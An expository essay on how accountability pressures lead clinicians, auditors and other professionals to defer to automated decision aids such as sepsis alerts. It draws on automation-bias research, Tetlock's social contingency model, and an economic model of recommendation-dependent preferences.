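# Defensive Deference to Decision Aids: How Accountability Can Increase Reliance on Automated Advice

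## Accountability, decision aids and defensive deference

Defensive deference means relying on a decision aid more than one's own reading of the evidence warrants, because following its advice is easier to defend than departing from it. It can arise wherever a system or fixed procedure recommends what to do, a person makes the final decision, and someone else will later judge that decision, as in hospitals, courts and cockpits.

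*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays a case that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described to the Wall Street Journal. An automated alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia and she thought the algorithm didn't account for it. As she understood the hospital's rules, nurses had to follow the sepsis protocol when a patient was flagged, they needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and a nurse who overrode it and was wrong could face discipline. So she drew the blood, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

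The hospital disputes Beebe's version of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocols are recommendations, that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her judgment and contact the physician. That may be true, but Beebe acted on what she expected to happen to her. Accountability is a person's expectation of having to justify their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them. A lenient policy doesn't change that expectation if staff have never heard of it or don't believe it.

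Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. In Beebe's account, a nurse answers to her hospital for her response to an alert, the ground rule is the sepsis protocol, and the consequence is discipline. The hospital is her audience, the party she expects to answer to. A supervisor, court, regulator, voter or colleague can also be an audience. The sepsis alert is a decision aid, a system or fixed procedure that recommends an action or judgment while a person keeps the final decision. Deference means adopting the aid's recommendation in place of one's own judgment, and an override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

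Suppose the hospital's software also logs the alert and the nurse's response, so that anyone can review them later. If she follows an alert that was wrong, a reviewer will see that she kept to protocol, but if she overrides one that was right, the reviewer will see that she ignored a warning. The second mistake is much harder to explain, even if she thinks it unlikely.

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in October 2025, responds to this worry. It would bar employers from punishing health professionals for overriding a decision aid in line with the bill's rules. It would also restrict the sharing of "override data", meaning any data on adherence to or deviation from an aid's output, including audit data. The restriction has an exception for malpractice and negligence actions, so the bill would protect a nurse from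 her employer, but she could still have to justify her decision in court. As of August 2026, LegiScan showed no action on the bill beyond its introduction.

Accountability alone does not determine whether a clinician defers to an alert. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused when his charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids because of a sepsis alert, as Scientific American reports in *AI enters the exam room*. Hart had seen that the patient had a dialysis catheter, and he warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. He kept refusing until a physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding volume. At the time, his colleagues took his objection as defiance. One difference from Beebe's case is the risk to the patient, since fluid in the lungs is much more harmful than a needless blood draw.

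Two anecdotes from nurses who have criticised these systems don't show how common this is. Becker's Hospital Review also cites a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, in which 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Within that group, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has an interest in the answer and the breakdown rests on about 250 people, but it does suggest that some other nurses understand their position as Beebe does.

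### Three reasons for following wrong advice

Bad reliance on machines is usually called automation bias. In *Automation bias*, a study of pilots flying simulated scenarios, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for errors that come from relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other information. These are either omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, or commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation from the aid.

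If the alert was wrong, Beebe made a commission error. Yet she had other information and was confident about what it meant, so she was not using the alert as a substitute for it. A chart reviewer would see the same entry whether she had been careless, too trusting of the alert, or trying to protect herself, so it helps to distinguish these reasons.

One reason is that people don't check the aid against other information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students ran a simplified flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students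 who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one student followed none of them.

The students more likely followed the aid because the joystick task kept them busy and the aid let them skip the gauges than because they had too much faith in it. They underestimated its accuracy, thinking its directives were right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. But some students may have seen the gauges and discounted them, and counting errors can't distinguish them from students who never looked. Skitka raises this problem herself, and her later scenario studies put the automated and non-automated information equally in view so that nobody could miss either.

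People also defer to an aid because they believe it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how a person treats contrary evidence. The bias is "weak" when someone never consults the evidence, and "strong" when someone considers it but still gives the aid more weight than its record deserves. As an example of the strong kind, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. They also cite a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, which shows the bias more clearly. Among players who had independently judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 44 percent chose to cooperate when advice labelled as coming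 from an AI encouraged it, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

A reviewer of the paper objected that a pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate may be rational to prefer the machine's. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how good the system is, regardless of the user's confidence in herself. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data underrepresent applicants with irregular income, but still defers to its score for such an applicant because the system has usually served him well. His self-doubt does not excuse him, since he had specific grounds to distrust the score in this case. This argument is convincing for the loan officer but weaker for the pathologists, because the experiment did not control for how confident they were, and some of the 67 switches may have been reasonable.

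People also defer to decision aids to protect themselves. A person can review all the information, believe the aid is wrong and still follow it because she fears the consequences of overriding it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish such cases from automation bias and attribute them to institutional incentives. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable predictors of behaviour but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also cite physicians who risk a reputation as "overprescribers", and even the loss of their licence, when they prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. Both examples are second-hand, but they show why better training in how to read the aid would not solve the problem,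 since these judges and doctors already doubt it.

In practice, clinicians may defer to a decision aid both because they believe it and because they want to protect themselves. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains others, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, which sounds like belief. Other clinicians in the same article warned that penalties for overriding the system would make staff rely on it more. A nurse who expects to follow every alert for self-protection has little reason to keep examining patients for signs that an alert is mistaken, and may stop doing so.

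### How to tell self-protection from the other two

A test for defensive deference holds the aid's information fixed and changes either the audience or what people expect the audience to prefer. For example, two wards could have the same patients, alerts and published accuracy figures, but in one a manager reviews every override, while in the other a manager with equal powers reviews every needless blood draw. If nurses in the first ward follow more alerts, neither belief in the aid nor inattention readily explains the difference, because the aid is the same and both groups expect scrutiny. Klingbeil's trust game instead varied the label on the advice, so it measures belief in the source.

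Comparing nurses who have an audience with nurses who have none is a weaker test, because any scrutiny can make people work harder. Nurses with an audience might behave differently only because they have started to look at the chart. A study can avoid this problem by varying what nurses expect the audience to prefer while keeping the amount of scrutiny constant.

Even the better version of the test has a flaw. If the head of intensive care wants nurses to follow alerts, a nurse may reasonably infer that the alerts are good, so her belief changes along with her incentives. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between what accountable people say they think and how they actually think, which suggests asking the nurse privately how likely sepsis is. If her private estimate stays the same while her decisions shift towards the alert, she is protecting herself. The test also needs many decisions or many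 people, because nobody can rerun Beebe's shift under a different manager. Her own account is the only evidence of her motive.

### Justified and defensive deference

Deference is justified when the aid is more accurate than the person on that kind of case. This can hold even when people make many automation errors. In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed events and followed bad directives, but they still got 88.67 of the 100 events right on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They would have done better still by using the aid and checking the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify, or can verify only very slowly. Human intervention might then be undesirable.

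The pathologists switched to the AI's estimate 67 times. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. By that count, deferring did slightly more harm than good, but an observer who saw only the switches could not have told the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

Beebe's negative test is weaker evidence than it seems, for a similar reason. Even if only one in twenty patients with such an alert has sepsis, drawing blood may be the right response every time, because the draw does little harm and untreated sepsis can kill. A nurse who reasons this way will draw blood, and so will a nurse who fears being disciplined.

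Deference can be both justified and defensive. "Justified" refers to the aid's accuracy relative to the person's, and "defensive" refers to the person's reason for following it. A doctor who has a low opinion of an excellent tool, and follows it only to avoid a lawsuit, is deferring defensively, but her patients still benefit. So evidence that accountability increases deference does not by itself show that accountability makes decisions worse. That depends on how good the aid is and in which cases people stop overriding it.

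### Accountability as a remedy for automation bias

Researchers in this field first treated accountability as a remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested it as a "debiasing" intervention. The idea is sensible, because if people rely on an aid to save effort, expecting to have to explain themselves should make the effort worthwhile. Tetlock and Mellers list studies of judgment without machines in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypotheses. They also list studies in which accountability made people more committed to sunk costs and more easily distracted by uninformative cues. Early results with automation were mixed, and Mosier and colleagues found that assigning accountability to pilots made no significant difference to their performance.

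The effect of accountability depends largely on what evaluators judge. Under process accountability they judge mainly how a person reached a decision, and under outcome accountability mainly how it turned out. A nurse has to show that she followed a sound procedure in the first case and that she was right about the patient in the second.

Laboratory studies tend to favour process accountability, and Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, explain why those results may not carry over to a workplace. One proposed reason for the success of process accountability is that people feel safe from blame as long as they can point to a defensible procedure. But most of the experiments did not tell participants which procedures their evaluators thought good. People who don't know this have to prepare for any objection, which makes their thinking more thorough and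 even-handed. Staff at a hospital with a sepsis protocol, by contrast, know which procedure is defensible, and it may be to do what the alert recommends.

Accountability can make people think harder, but it can also lead them to adopt whatever position they expect their audience to accept, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. People who expect their audience to favour the aid may therefore favour it too. Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability could encourage this heuristic wherever the norms are well known, and that heavy-handed versions could lead people to conform to defective practices. They offer this as a possibility, since most of the experiments they reviewed had removed the condition that would produce such conformity.

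## How people respond when they know what an audience wants

A nurse who knows that her manager wants staff to follow alerts can satisfy him without thinking much about the patient, but she can't do this if she has no idea what he wants. Whether people know what their audience wants is central to the social contingency model, a theory of accountability that Tetlock proposed in 1985. Two of its assumptions, as Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises them, are that people everywhere have to account for their conduct and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. A third is that people are "cognitive misers", who like to make up their minds quickly and with little effort.

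Given these assumptions, a person's response to accountability depends on whether she knows the audience's views and whether she has already taken a position. If she knows the views and hasn't taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt them, which spares her from weighing pros and cons. This is called the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know the views, she has to prepare for objections from any side. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism, and it should make her thinking more balanced.

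Once she has committed herself, moving towards the audience's view would look spineless, and dwelling on objections would weaken her own case. So she puts most of her effort into finding reasons why she was right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. Fox and Staw found a form of it in a 1979 experiment, where decision-makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

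People can also combine these strategies. Someone who faces an unknown audience may guess its views, shift their own views towards that guess and still prepare for objections.

### An experiment on political attitudes

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three predictions at once. Their 325 participants gave opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California and a nuclear weapons freeze. One group answered anonymously. The other three expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about the partner's views, one expected a consistent liberal and one a consistent conservative.

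About half of the participants listed their thoughts on each issue before stating their attitudes, and the rest listed them afterwards. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, and to whom. The researchers measured attitudes on seven-point scales and averaged the ratings, with higher scores indicating more liberal views.

The researchers also scored the listed thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well she connects them. A participant who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who felt torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and one who explained how the answer depends on whose viewpoint you take scored 5.

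| Expected audience | Liberalism, thoughts listed first | Liberalism, attitudes stated first | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Complexity, attitudes stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who listed their thoughts first behaved much as Tetlock and colleagues had predicted. They averaged 4.80 on the liberalism scale with no audience, 5.49 before a liberal and 4.37 before a conservative. Their thinking became significantly more complex only when they did not know the audience's views. In that group, the complexity score rose from 1.56 to 2.05, while attitudes barely moved, from 4.80 to 4.68. This suggests that they did not just retreat to the middle of the scale, which the researchers had worried about because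 it would take no thought.

Among participants who stated their attitudes first, accountability made thinking simpler. Complexity fell from 1.64 without an audience to between 1.32 and 1.47 with one, although the drop with a conservative audience was only borderline significant. Committing to a position led people to bolster it only when they expected to defend it to someone. Anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether or not they stated their attitudes first.

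The changes in complexity are modest. Even the highest average, 2.05, is well short of the 3 given for seeing two sides of an issue. The audience also had little power, because a fellow participant could disapprove but hardly punish anyone. Expecting this audience still made people more nervous, and they averaged 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.11 for the anonymous group. A supervisor who controls promotions might produce a larger shift, but this experiment can't show how much larger.

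People who knew their audience's views sometimes still considered both sides. Most participants leaned liberal, so they usually disagreed with a conservative partner. Those who listed their thoughts before meeting a conservative mixed liberal and conservative points about as evenly as those who didn't know their audience's views. Similarly, a nurse who distrusts an alert but whose manager favours it may feel torn, even if she ends up following it.

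### Conformity that took some thought

Participants who stated their attitudes straight away did not move significantly towards their audience, even though they knew as much about their partner as the participants who listed their thoughts first. Their attitudes averaged 4.71 with a liberal audience and 4.67 with a conservative one (third column of the table).

Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift in both orders because they saw strategic attitude shifting as a heuristic, a low-effort rule so well practised that it might be automatic. If so, a few minutes of writing should have made no difference. They had also described an alternative in advance, in which people prepare for a conversation by imagining how the other person thinks, which brings that person's arguments to mind. The results fit this alternative better. When the researchers statistically controlled for the number of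 liberal and conservative thoughts that people listed, the attitude shift shrank but did not disappear.

"Acceptability heuristic" is still a reasonable name for adopting the position that an audience will accept, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that people do this without thinking. The writing period may have given participants more time to realise that they would have to face this partner. Even if so, conformity depended on having time to think about the audience.

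Making people reflect may not reduce their deference if they know what their audience wants. Suppose a hospital requires a nurse to write a justification before she responds to an alert. If she knows that her manager favours the alerts, she may spend the time writing the argument he would make instead of examining the patient's chart. A nurse with only seconds to respond can't work out an argument for each patient, but she may have had months to learn what her manager thinks of alerts in general.

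The result also complicates detecting self-protection by asking a nurse privately how likely sepsis is. Participants wrote down their thoughts under a promise of confidentiality, yet those thoughts still shifted toward the audience's views. Those who listed thoughts first averaged 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue when the audience was liberal, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 when it was conservative. A nurse's private estimate could likewise change because of her manager's preference, with no new evidence about the patient or the alert. If her estimate and her decision both change, asking her privately can't establish her motive.

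Such shifts may not last. Interviewed for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back once the audience is gone. He added that people sometimes conform deliberately and sometimes without noticing. The 1989 experiment measured attitudes only once, so its results don't show whether the shifts lasted.

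### When accountability improves judgment

In 1999, Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider literature on when accountability reduces cognitive biases, has no effect on them, or makes them worse. Tetlock replied to Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the useful ones need careful design.

Before they decide, people need to learn that they will have to explain themselves, and they should feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. They should respect the audience but not know its views. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. They should also see the audience as legitimate, because people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their own views more strongly or disengage from the task.

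A hospital with a sepsis protocol could satisfy nearly all of these conditions. Its reviewers may be expert, respected and interested in accuracy, and nurses may know in advance that someone will read the log. But if the nurses know that the reviewers want them to follow alerts, the condition that protects against conformity is missing. If the reviewers work for the company that sells the software, nurses may not see them as legitimate and may override alerts more often out of defiance.

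Even under good conditions, people can think more without judging better. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked undergraduates to make predictions about people, such as the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant details, for instance that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Such details tend to make predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect, and the effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify themselves. Accountable participants also responded more to additional relevant information. They used more of both kinds of information without getting better at telling which facts mattered. Similarly, a clinician who prepares for every possible objection might let trivial details in a chart outweigh an accurate alert.

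The laboratory evidence for process accountability also has limits. Wierenga and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, found that process accountability led to better judgment than outcome accountability in simple tasks where people could add up separate cues, but not in tasks where the cues had to make sense as a whole. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify their process were less confident, but they were no more accurate and did not change their strategy. Making clinicians explain how they reached a decision may therefore do little to improve their diagnoses, even if nobody has told them which explanation to give.

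### Auditors and advertising staff

The 1989 experiment concerned political attitudes, which have no correct answer. Auditors, unlike its participants, have a professional duty to get their judgments right, and they often know what their superiors prefer. In *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, Duh, Chang and Chen (2007) studied 136 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm in Taiwan, who averaged less than two years' experience.

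In one task, a client attributed a sharp rise in its gross margin to changes in its sales mix and better technology. The auditors rated from 0 to 100 how likely this explanation was to account for the rise, once before and once after learning what their manager thought. Auditors whose manager trusted the client raised their rating by an average of 7.50 points, while those with a sceptical manager lowered theirs by 8.46. A third group, whose manager asked for objectivity, lowered theirs by 2.73.

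These results suggest conformity, but only weakly. The three groups had only 11 to 13 auditors each, and their final ratings did not differ significantly. The trusting manager's group and the sceptical manager's group differed significantly only after Duh and colleagues adjusted for the starting ratings. The trusting manager's group happened to start at 62.50 and the sceptical manager's at 73.08, so part of the movement could be two unusual starting averages moving back towards the middle. The trusting manager also pressed the auditors to finish on time, which alone might have made them more willing to accept the client's story.

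The manager's preference made no significant difference in a second task, where auditors checked a client's purchasing controls and found price discrepancies in two of 32 orders. Ratings of the client's explanation fell by 6.67 to 8.67 points in all three groups. Duh and colleagues attribute this result to the task's clear guidelines, which leave an auditor little room to justify the answer her manager would like. This suggests that firm rules can keep a superior's preferences from influencing staff. With a decision aid, though, the rule may be to follow the aid, and then both the rule and the superior encourage reliance on it.

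Duh and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with similar results. Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) found that auditors chose a clean audit opinion when they answered to a client whose wishes they knew, and a qualified opinion when they answered to a partner known to prefer one. Turner (2001) found that auditors whose reviewer was inclined to believe the client examined fewer items of evidence and stuck more closely to leads from the client's own explanation. The reviewer's known preference reduced the search, though the same behavior would look like automation bias if the explanation had come from a machine.

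Professionals who don't know a superior's views may guess them. *An Examination of the Effects of Accountability when Auditors are Uncertain* (2001) describes an experiment with senior audit managers who had to guess the views of the partners above them. Accountable managers' judgments agreed more closely with those they expected from the partners, but accountability did not significantly change how they processed information. They may have conformed to their guesses, or they may have reassured themselves by assuming the partners would agree with them. Measuring agreement can't show which explanation is right. Turner's auditors seem to have made a safer guess, since those with an unknown reviewer generally acted as if the reviewer were sceptical.

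Professional training can also make it harder to compare accountable and unaccountable people. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes a study of auditors and salespeople in *Accountability keeps decisions more honest –sometimes– says study of two professions* (2000). Accountability somewhat reduced the salespeople's tendency to distort information but had no effect on the auditors, who distorted less to begin with and seemed to act as if someone would always review their work. A study that finds no effect of accountability on experienced clinicians might have the same problem if its "unaccountable" group still imagined answering to a supervisor or a court.

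The closest parallel to a decision aid comes from advertising. *Do the Right Thing*, published in Marketing Science, reports a simulated meeting with staff from several agencies. They first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. From this design, one can estimate how much weight each person gave to the data and to their own judgment. The same could be done for a doctor who reads a risk score after examining a patient.

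Accountability had opposite effects in different departments. Research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour quantitative analysis, gave the data more weight when they expected to justify their predictions. Creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. A general increase in effort or caution would not easily explain this difference, because it should have moved both groups in the same direction.

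But nobody assigned these people to their departments at random. Creative staff may have believed in personal judgment long before they joined an agency, and having to justify themselves may have made them defend that belief. The paper's term for favouring the decision-making style of one's own constituency is "policy bolstering", which fits both conformity and commitment. The quality of the research also mattered to some extent, since accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative. Accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, so their confidence is a poor sign that they were right to follow or ignore the data.

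### Predictions for a decision aid

Applied to a person who receives a recommendation from a machine, the social contingency model gives a different prediction for each kind of audience.

| Situation | Likely response | Predicted effect on use of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The audience favours following the aid | Conformity | More deference, including when the person's own evidence points the other way |
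| The audience favours independent judgment | Conformity | More overrides, including overrides of correct advice |
| The audience's views are unknown | Pre-emptive self-criticism | More checking, with overrides rising or falling depending on what the person finds |
| The person has already committed to a position | Defensive bolstering | More defence of that position, whether it was to follow the aid or to reject it |

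In the first two situations, the same psychological tendency leads to opposite behaviour. An experiment in which scrutiny reduces reliance on an aid does not refute the model if participants thought the evaluator wanted independent thinking. But this flexibility also makes it easy to explain any result afterwards by supposing that participants guessed the evaluator's wishes. To test the model properly, researchers have to set those wishes in advance, or at least ask participants what they believed them to be.

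When people don't know the audience's views, the prediction is about how carefully they check the aid's advice, not how often they override it. If the aid is usually right, careful checking should often end in agreement with it. The audit studies also show that this situation may be rare, because people guess what the audience wants. Staff who have taken a training course on new software, for example, can probably guess that management wants them to use it.

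The effect of commitment depends on when the recommendation arrives. A radiologist who records her own reading before seeing the machine's has her own judgment to defend, but if she sees the machine's reading first and signs off on it, she may later defend that reading instead. This goes a little beyond the 1989 experiment. It found that commitment changed people's thoughts, but the participants had no later chance to change their minds.

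None of these predictions implies that people become better at telling good advice from bad. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at recognising signs of nuclear proliferation but require different amounts of evidence to raise the alarm. Audience pressure might only change how much evidence they require, so they make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. A nurse who learns that her manager dislikes overrides may similarly wait for stronger evidence before she contradicts an alert, without learning anything about when alerts are wrong.

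The table also covers only an audience of one person with one preference. Tetlock pointed out to Beck that people outside the laboratory answer to several audiences at once. A nurse's manager may favour the alert while the physician on duty wants her judgment, and the model as tested in 1989 doesn't predict whom she will try to please. It also leaves out how bad it may feel to be wrong after going against a recommendation, which could lead people to follow the aid even when the audience has no preference.

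Extending the findings on political attitudes to automated advice is an inference that needs its own tests. In the 1989 experiment, participants knew their partner's position on each issue. A nurse may know that her manager favours the alerts in general, but the alert's advice varies from patient to patient, so she would be conforming to a source of advice rather than a fixed opinion. Her decision can also turn out to be wrong in a way that an opinion on capital punishment can't, and fear of that may keep her attention on the patient. The advertising study is closer because its audiences preferred a kind of evidence rather than a particular answer, but market research still differs from an automated system that tells people what to do.

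People can also move away from a procedure when they are held accountable. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which participants received a simple additive rule for making probabilistic judgments. Those who had to answer for their accuracy relied on the rule less, apparently because they hoped to find something better.

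## A model of the cost of being wrong against a recommendation

The social contingency model predicts which way an audience will push a decision-maker, but not how far. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer an economic model that predicts how far. They assume that preferences are "recommendation-dependent", meaning that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker when it went against a recommendation, and they work out what a rational person would then do.

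In the model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action without knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. A doctor, for example, can order a test (safe) or send the patient home without one (risky), and the bad outcome is that the patient has the disease. A decision aid recommends one of the two actions. The aid may draw on information the doctor lacks, and she may know things that the aid's data leave out. Correct choices cost nothing, and mistakes have four possible costs:

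- c_I is the cost of playing safe when the outcome is good, here a needless test.
- c_II is the cost of taking the risk when the outcome is bad, here a missed disease.
- Δ_I is an extra loss for the doctor alone, if she orders a needless test against a recommendation not to test.
- Δ_II is an extra loss for the doctor alone, if she misses the disease after the aid recommended a test.

Society bears c_I and c_II, and the doctor takes them fully into account. Let p be the probability she assigns to disease after considering the aid's recommendation. Without the extra losses, the expected loss is p × c_II from skipping the test and (1 − p) × c_I from ordering it. She skips the test if the first is no larger than the second, which gives the first formula in the table. The other two formulas add the extra loss to the mistake that would go against the aid.

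| Situation | Highest p at which she takes the risk | With c_I = 1, c_II = 4, Δ_I = 1.25, Δ_II = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 20% |
| After a safe recommendation | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 10% |
| After a risky recommendation | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 36% |

Suppose the aid recommends a test for a patient whose risk the doctor puts at 15 percent. Skipping the test costs society 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 on average, and ordering it costs 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so she ought to skip it. But skipping it costs her personally 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so she orders the test. She still puts the risk at 15 percent, so this is defensive deference without automation bias.

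A recommendation not to test has the opposite effect. It raises her limit to 36 percent, so she will send home a patient she thinks has a 30 percent chance of being ill, even though a test would be better for society.

### Why advice can be worse than no advice

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow a given aid more often, or at least no less often, as the extra losses grow. When these losses are very large, people override the aid only if they are practically certain that it is wrong. Their decisions change only in cases where they are unsure. In the example, the extra loss after a safe recommendation affects decisions only for patients with a risk between 10 and 20 percent, not for those at 5 or 25 percent.

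Society's losses also rise, or at best stay the same, because the doctor makes less use of what she alone knows. Suppose she judges that half of 100 patients have a 15 percent risk and half have a 40 percent risk. Without an aid, she tests only the second group, and the expected loss to society is 60. Then the hospital installs an aid so cautious that it recommends a test for everyone. Its advice contains no information, but she now tests all 100 patients, even though she can still tell the two groups apart, and the expected loss rises to 72.5.

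A designer could fix this aid by making it less cautious. But McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings every rule for giving recommendations does worse than giving none. Their proof relies on very large extra losses in both directions and an aid that knows much less than the person using it. Without the extra losses, someone who interprets the advice correctly can't be worse off on average for having it.

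The harm can also be slight. In the paper's main illustration, the doctor and the aid each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if the two add up to at least 1. With costs of 1 and 4, the doctor loses an average of 0.40 per patient without the aid. An aid that recommends a test whenever its number exceeds one half reduces this to 0.200 if she faces no extra loss, and to 0.206 if Δ_II is 5. Defensive deference wastes only about 3 percent of the aid's benefit here, because the aid's number is as informative as hers.

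An extra loss for failed overrides can even help when the doctor's own priorities are wrong. If she assigns a needless test a loss of 2 when the true loss is 1, she will skip tests at up to 33 percent risk. When the aid recommends testing, an extra loss of 5 for a failed override lowers her limit to 18 percent, close to the 20 percent that is best for society.

### Where the extra loss might come from

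McLaughlin and Spiess assume the extra loss and do not measure it. One reason they give for it is institutional, because a failed override is harder to defend in an audit. A manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the pre-employment test result was favourable than if it was unfavourable. Doctors may similarly fear malpractice suits, and judges may fear criticism for releasing someone a risk tool rated as dangerous.

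They expect Δ_II to be larger than Δ_I in many institutions, since needless caution is harder to detect. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, so a manager who turns down a candidate against the test's advice has little to fear. If they are right, accountability should make people heed an aid's warnings more than its reassurances.

The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. What counts as a loss depends on a person's reference point. If people compare their result with what they would have got by following the recommendation, and give losses λ times the weight of gains, then Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II. The numbers in the table correspond to a λ of 2.25.

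Loss aversion does not depend on accountability. A doctor whose decisions nobody will ever review could still hate being wrong after ignoring good advice. So even clear evidence of recommendation-dependent preferences would not show that accountability caused them.

The experiments that McLaughlin and Spiess cite fit their assumption but also have other explanations. For example, people follow advice more when they see it before making a provisional judgment of their own. This may be because the advice becomes their reference point, or because people who judge first stick to their initial judgment. The model also predicts that people with less experience or information defer more, and some studies in healthcare and social services found this pattern. But the pattern could also arise because people who know less have better reason to trust the aid.

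### Changing or withholding the advice

If doctors are too ready to follow recommendations to test, the aid could recommend tests less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the right adjustment under certain conditions, though it may achieve little. In the random-number illustration, the best cut-off for recommending a test rises from 0.50 to about 0.515, and the average loss falls only from 0.2063 to 0.2061.

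The result assumes that the doctor's private information is independent of the aid's, given what both know. It also assumes that a single number can summarise each side's information, with a higher number always meaning a higher risk. The proof covers only small extra losses. The doctor also has to understand the new rule. When an aid reserves its warnings for riskier patients, each warning indicates a higher risk, and a doctor who doesn't know this will misjudge it.

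In the illustration, an aid that made the decision itself would order a test whenever its number exceeded 0.20. The best cut-off for advice is far higher, because the doctor adds her own information. A hospital that used the higher cut-off and missed a disease might have to explain why its aid advised against a test that the aid's own calculation supported.

Another remedy is to let the aid answer "don't know" when it is unsure, as Shashikumar and colleagues proposed in 2021 for predicting sepsis. A doctor cannot override a neutral answer, so McLaughlin and Spiess assume that it carries no extra loss. They prove that a designer who can use such answers can always do at least as well as both the doctor alone and the aid alone. In the illustration, a neutral answer reduces the average loss from 0.206 to 0.136. If failed overrides carried no extra loss, it would still reduce the average from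 0.200 to 0.133, so nearly all of the gain comes from telling the doctor more about the patient.

Some aids show a risk score without stating a recommendation, and their designers can hide scores near the borderline. In another of the paper's examples, both mistakes cost 1. Suppose that missing a disease costs the doctor an extra 2 whenever the score was above 50 percent. If the score is just under 50, she relies on her own examination and tests about half of these patients. If it is just over 50, she tests all of them, however reassuring the examination. Hiding the scores in this narrow range makes her use her own judgment again.

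Hiding scores withholds information from staff, so it makes decisions worse if they have no particular fear of overriding the aid. A hospital would need to know that the fear exists before trying this. Hiding scores also fails if reviewers treat the absence of a score as a warning and blame the doctor who then misses a disease.

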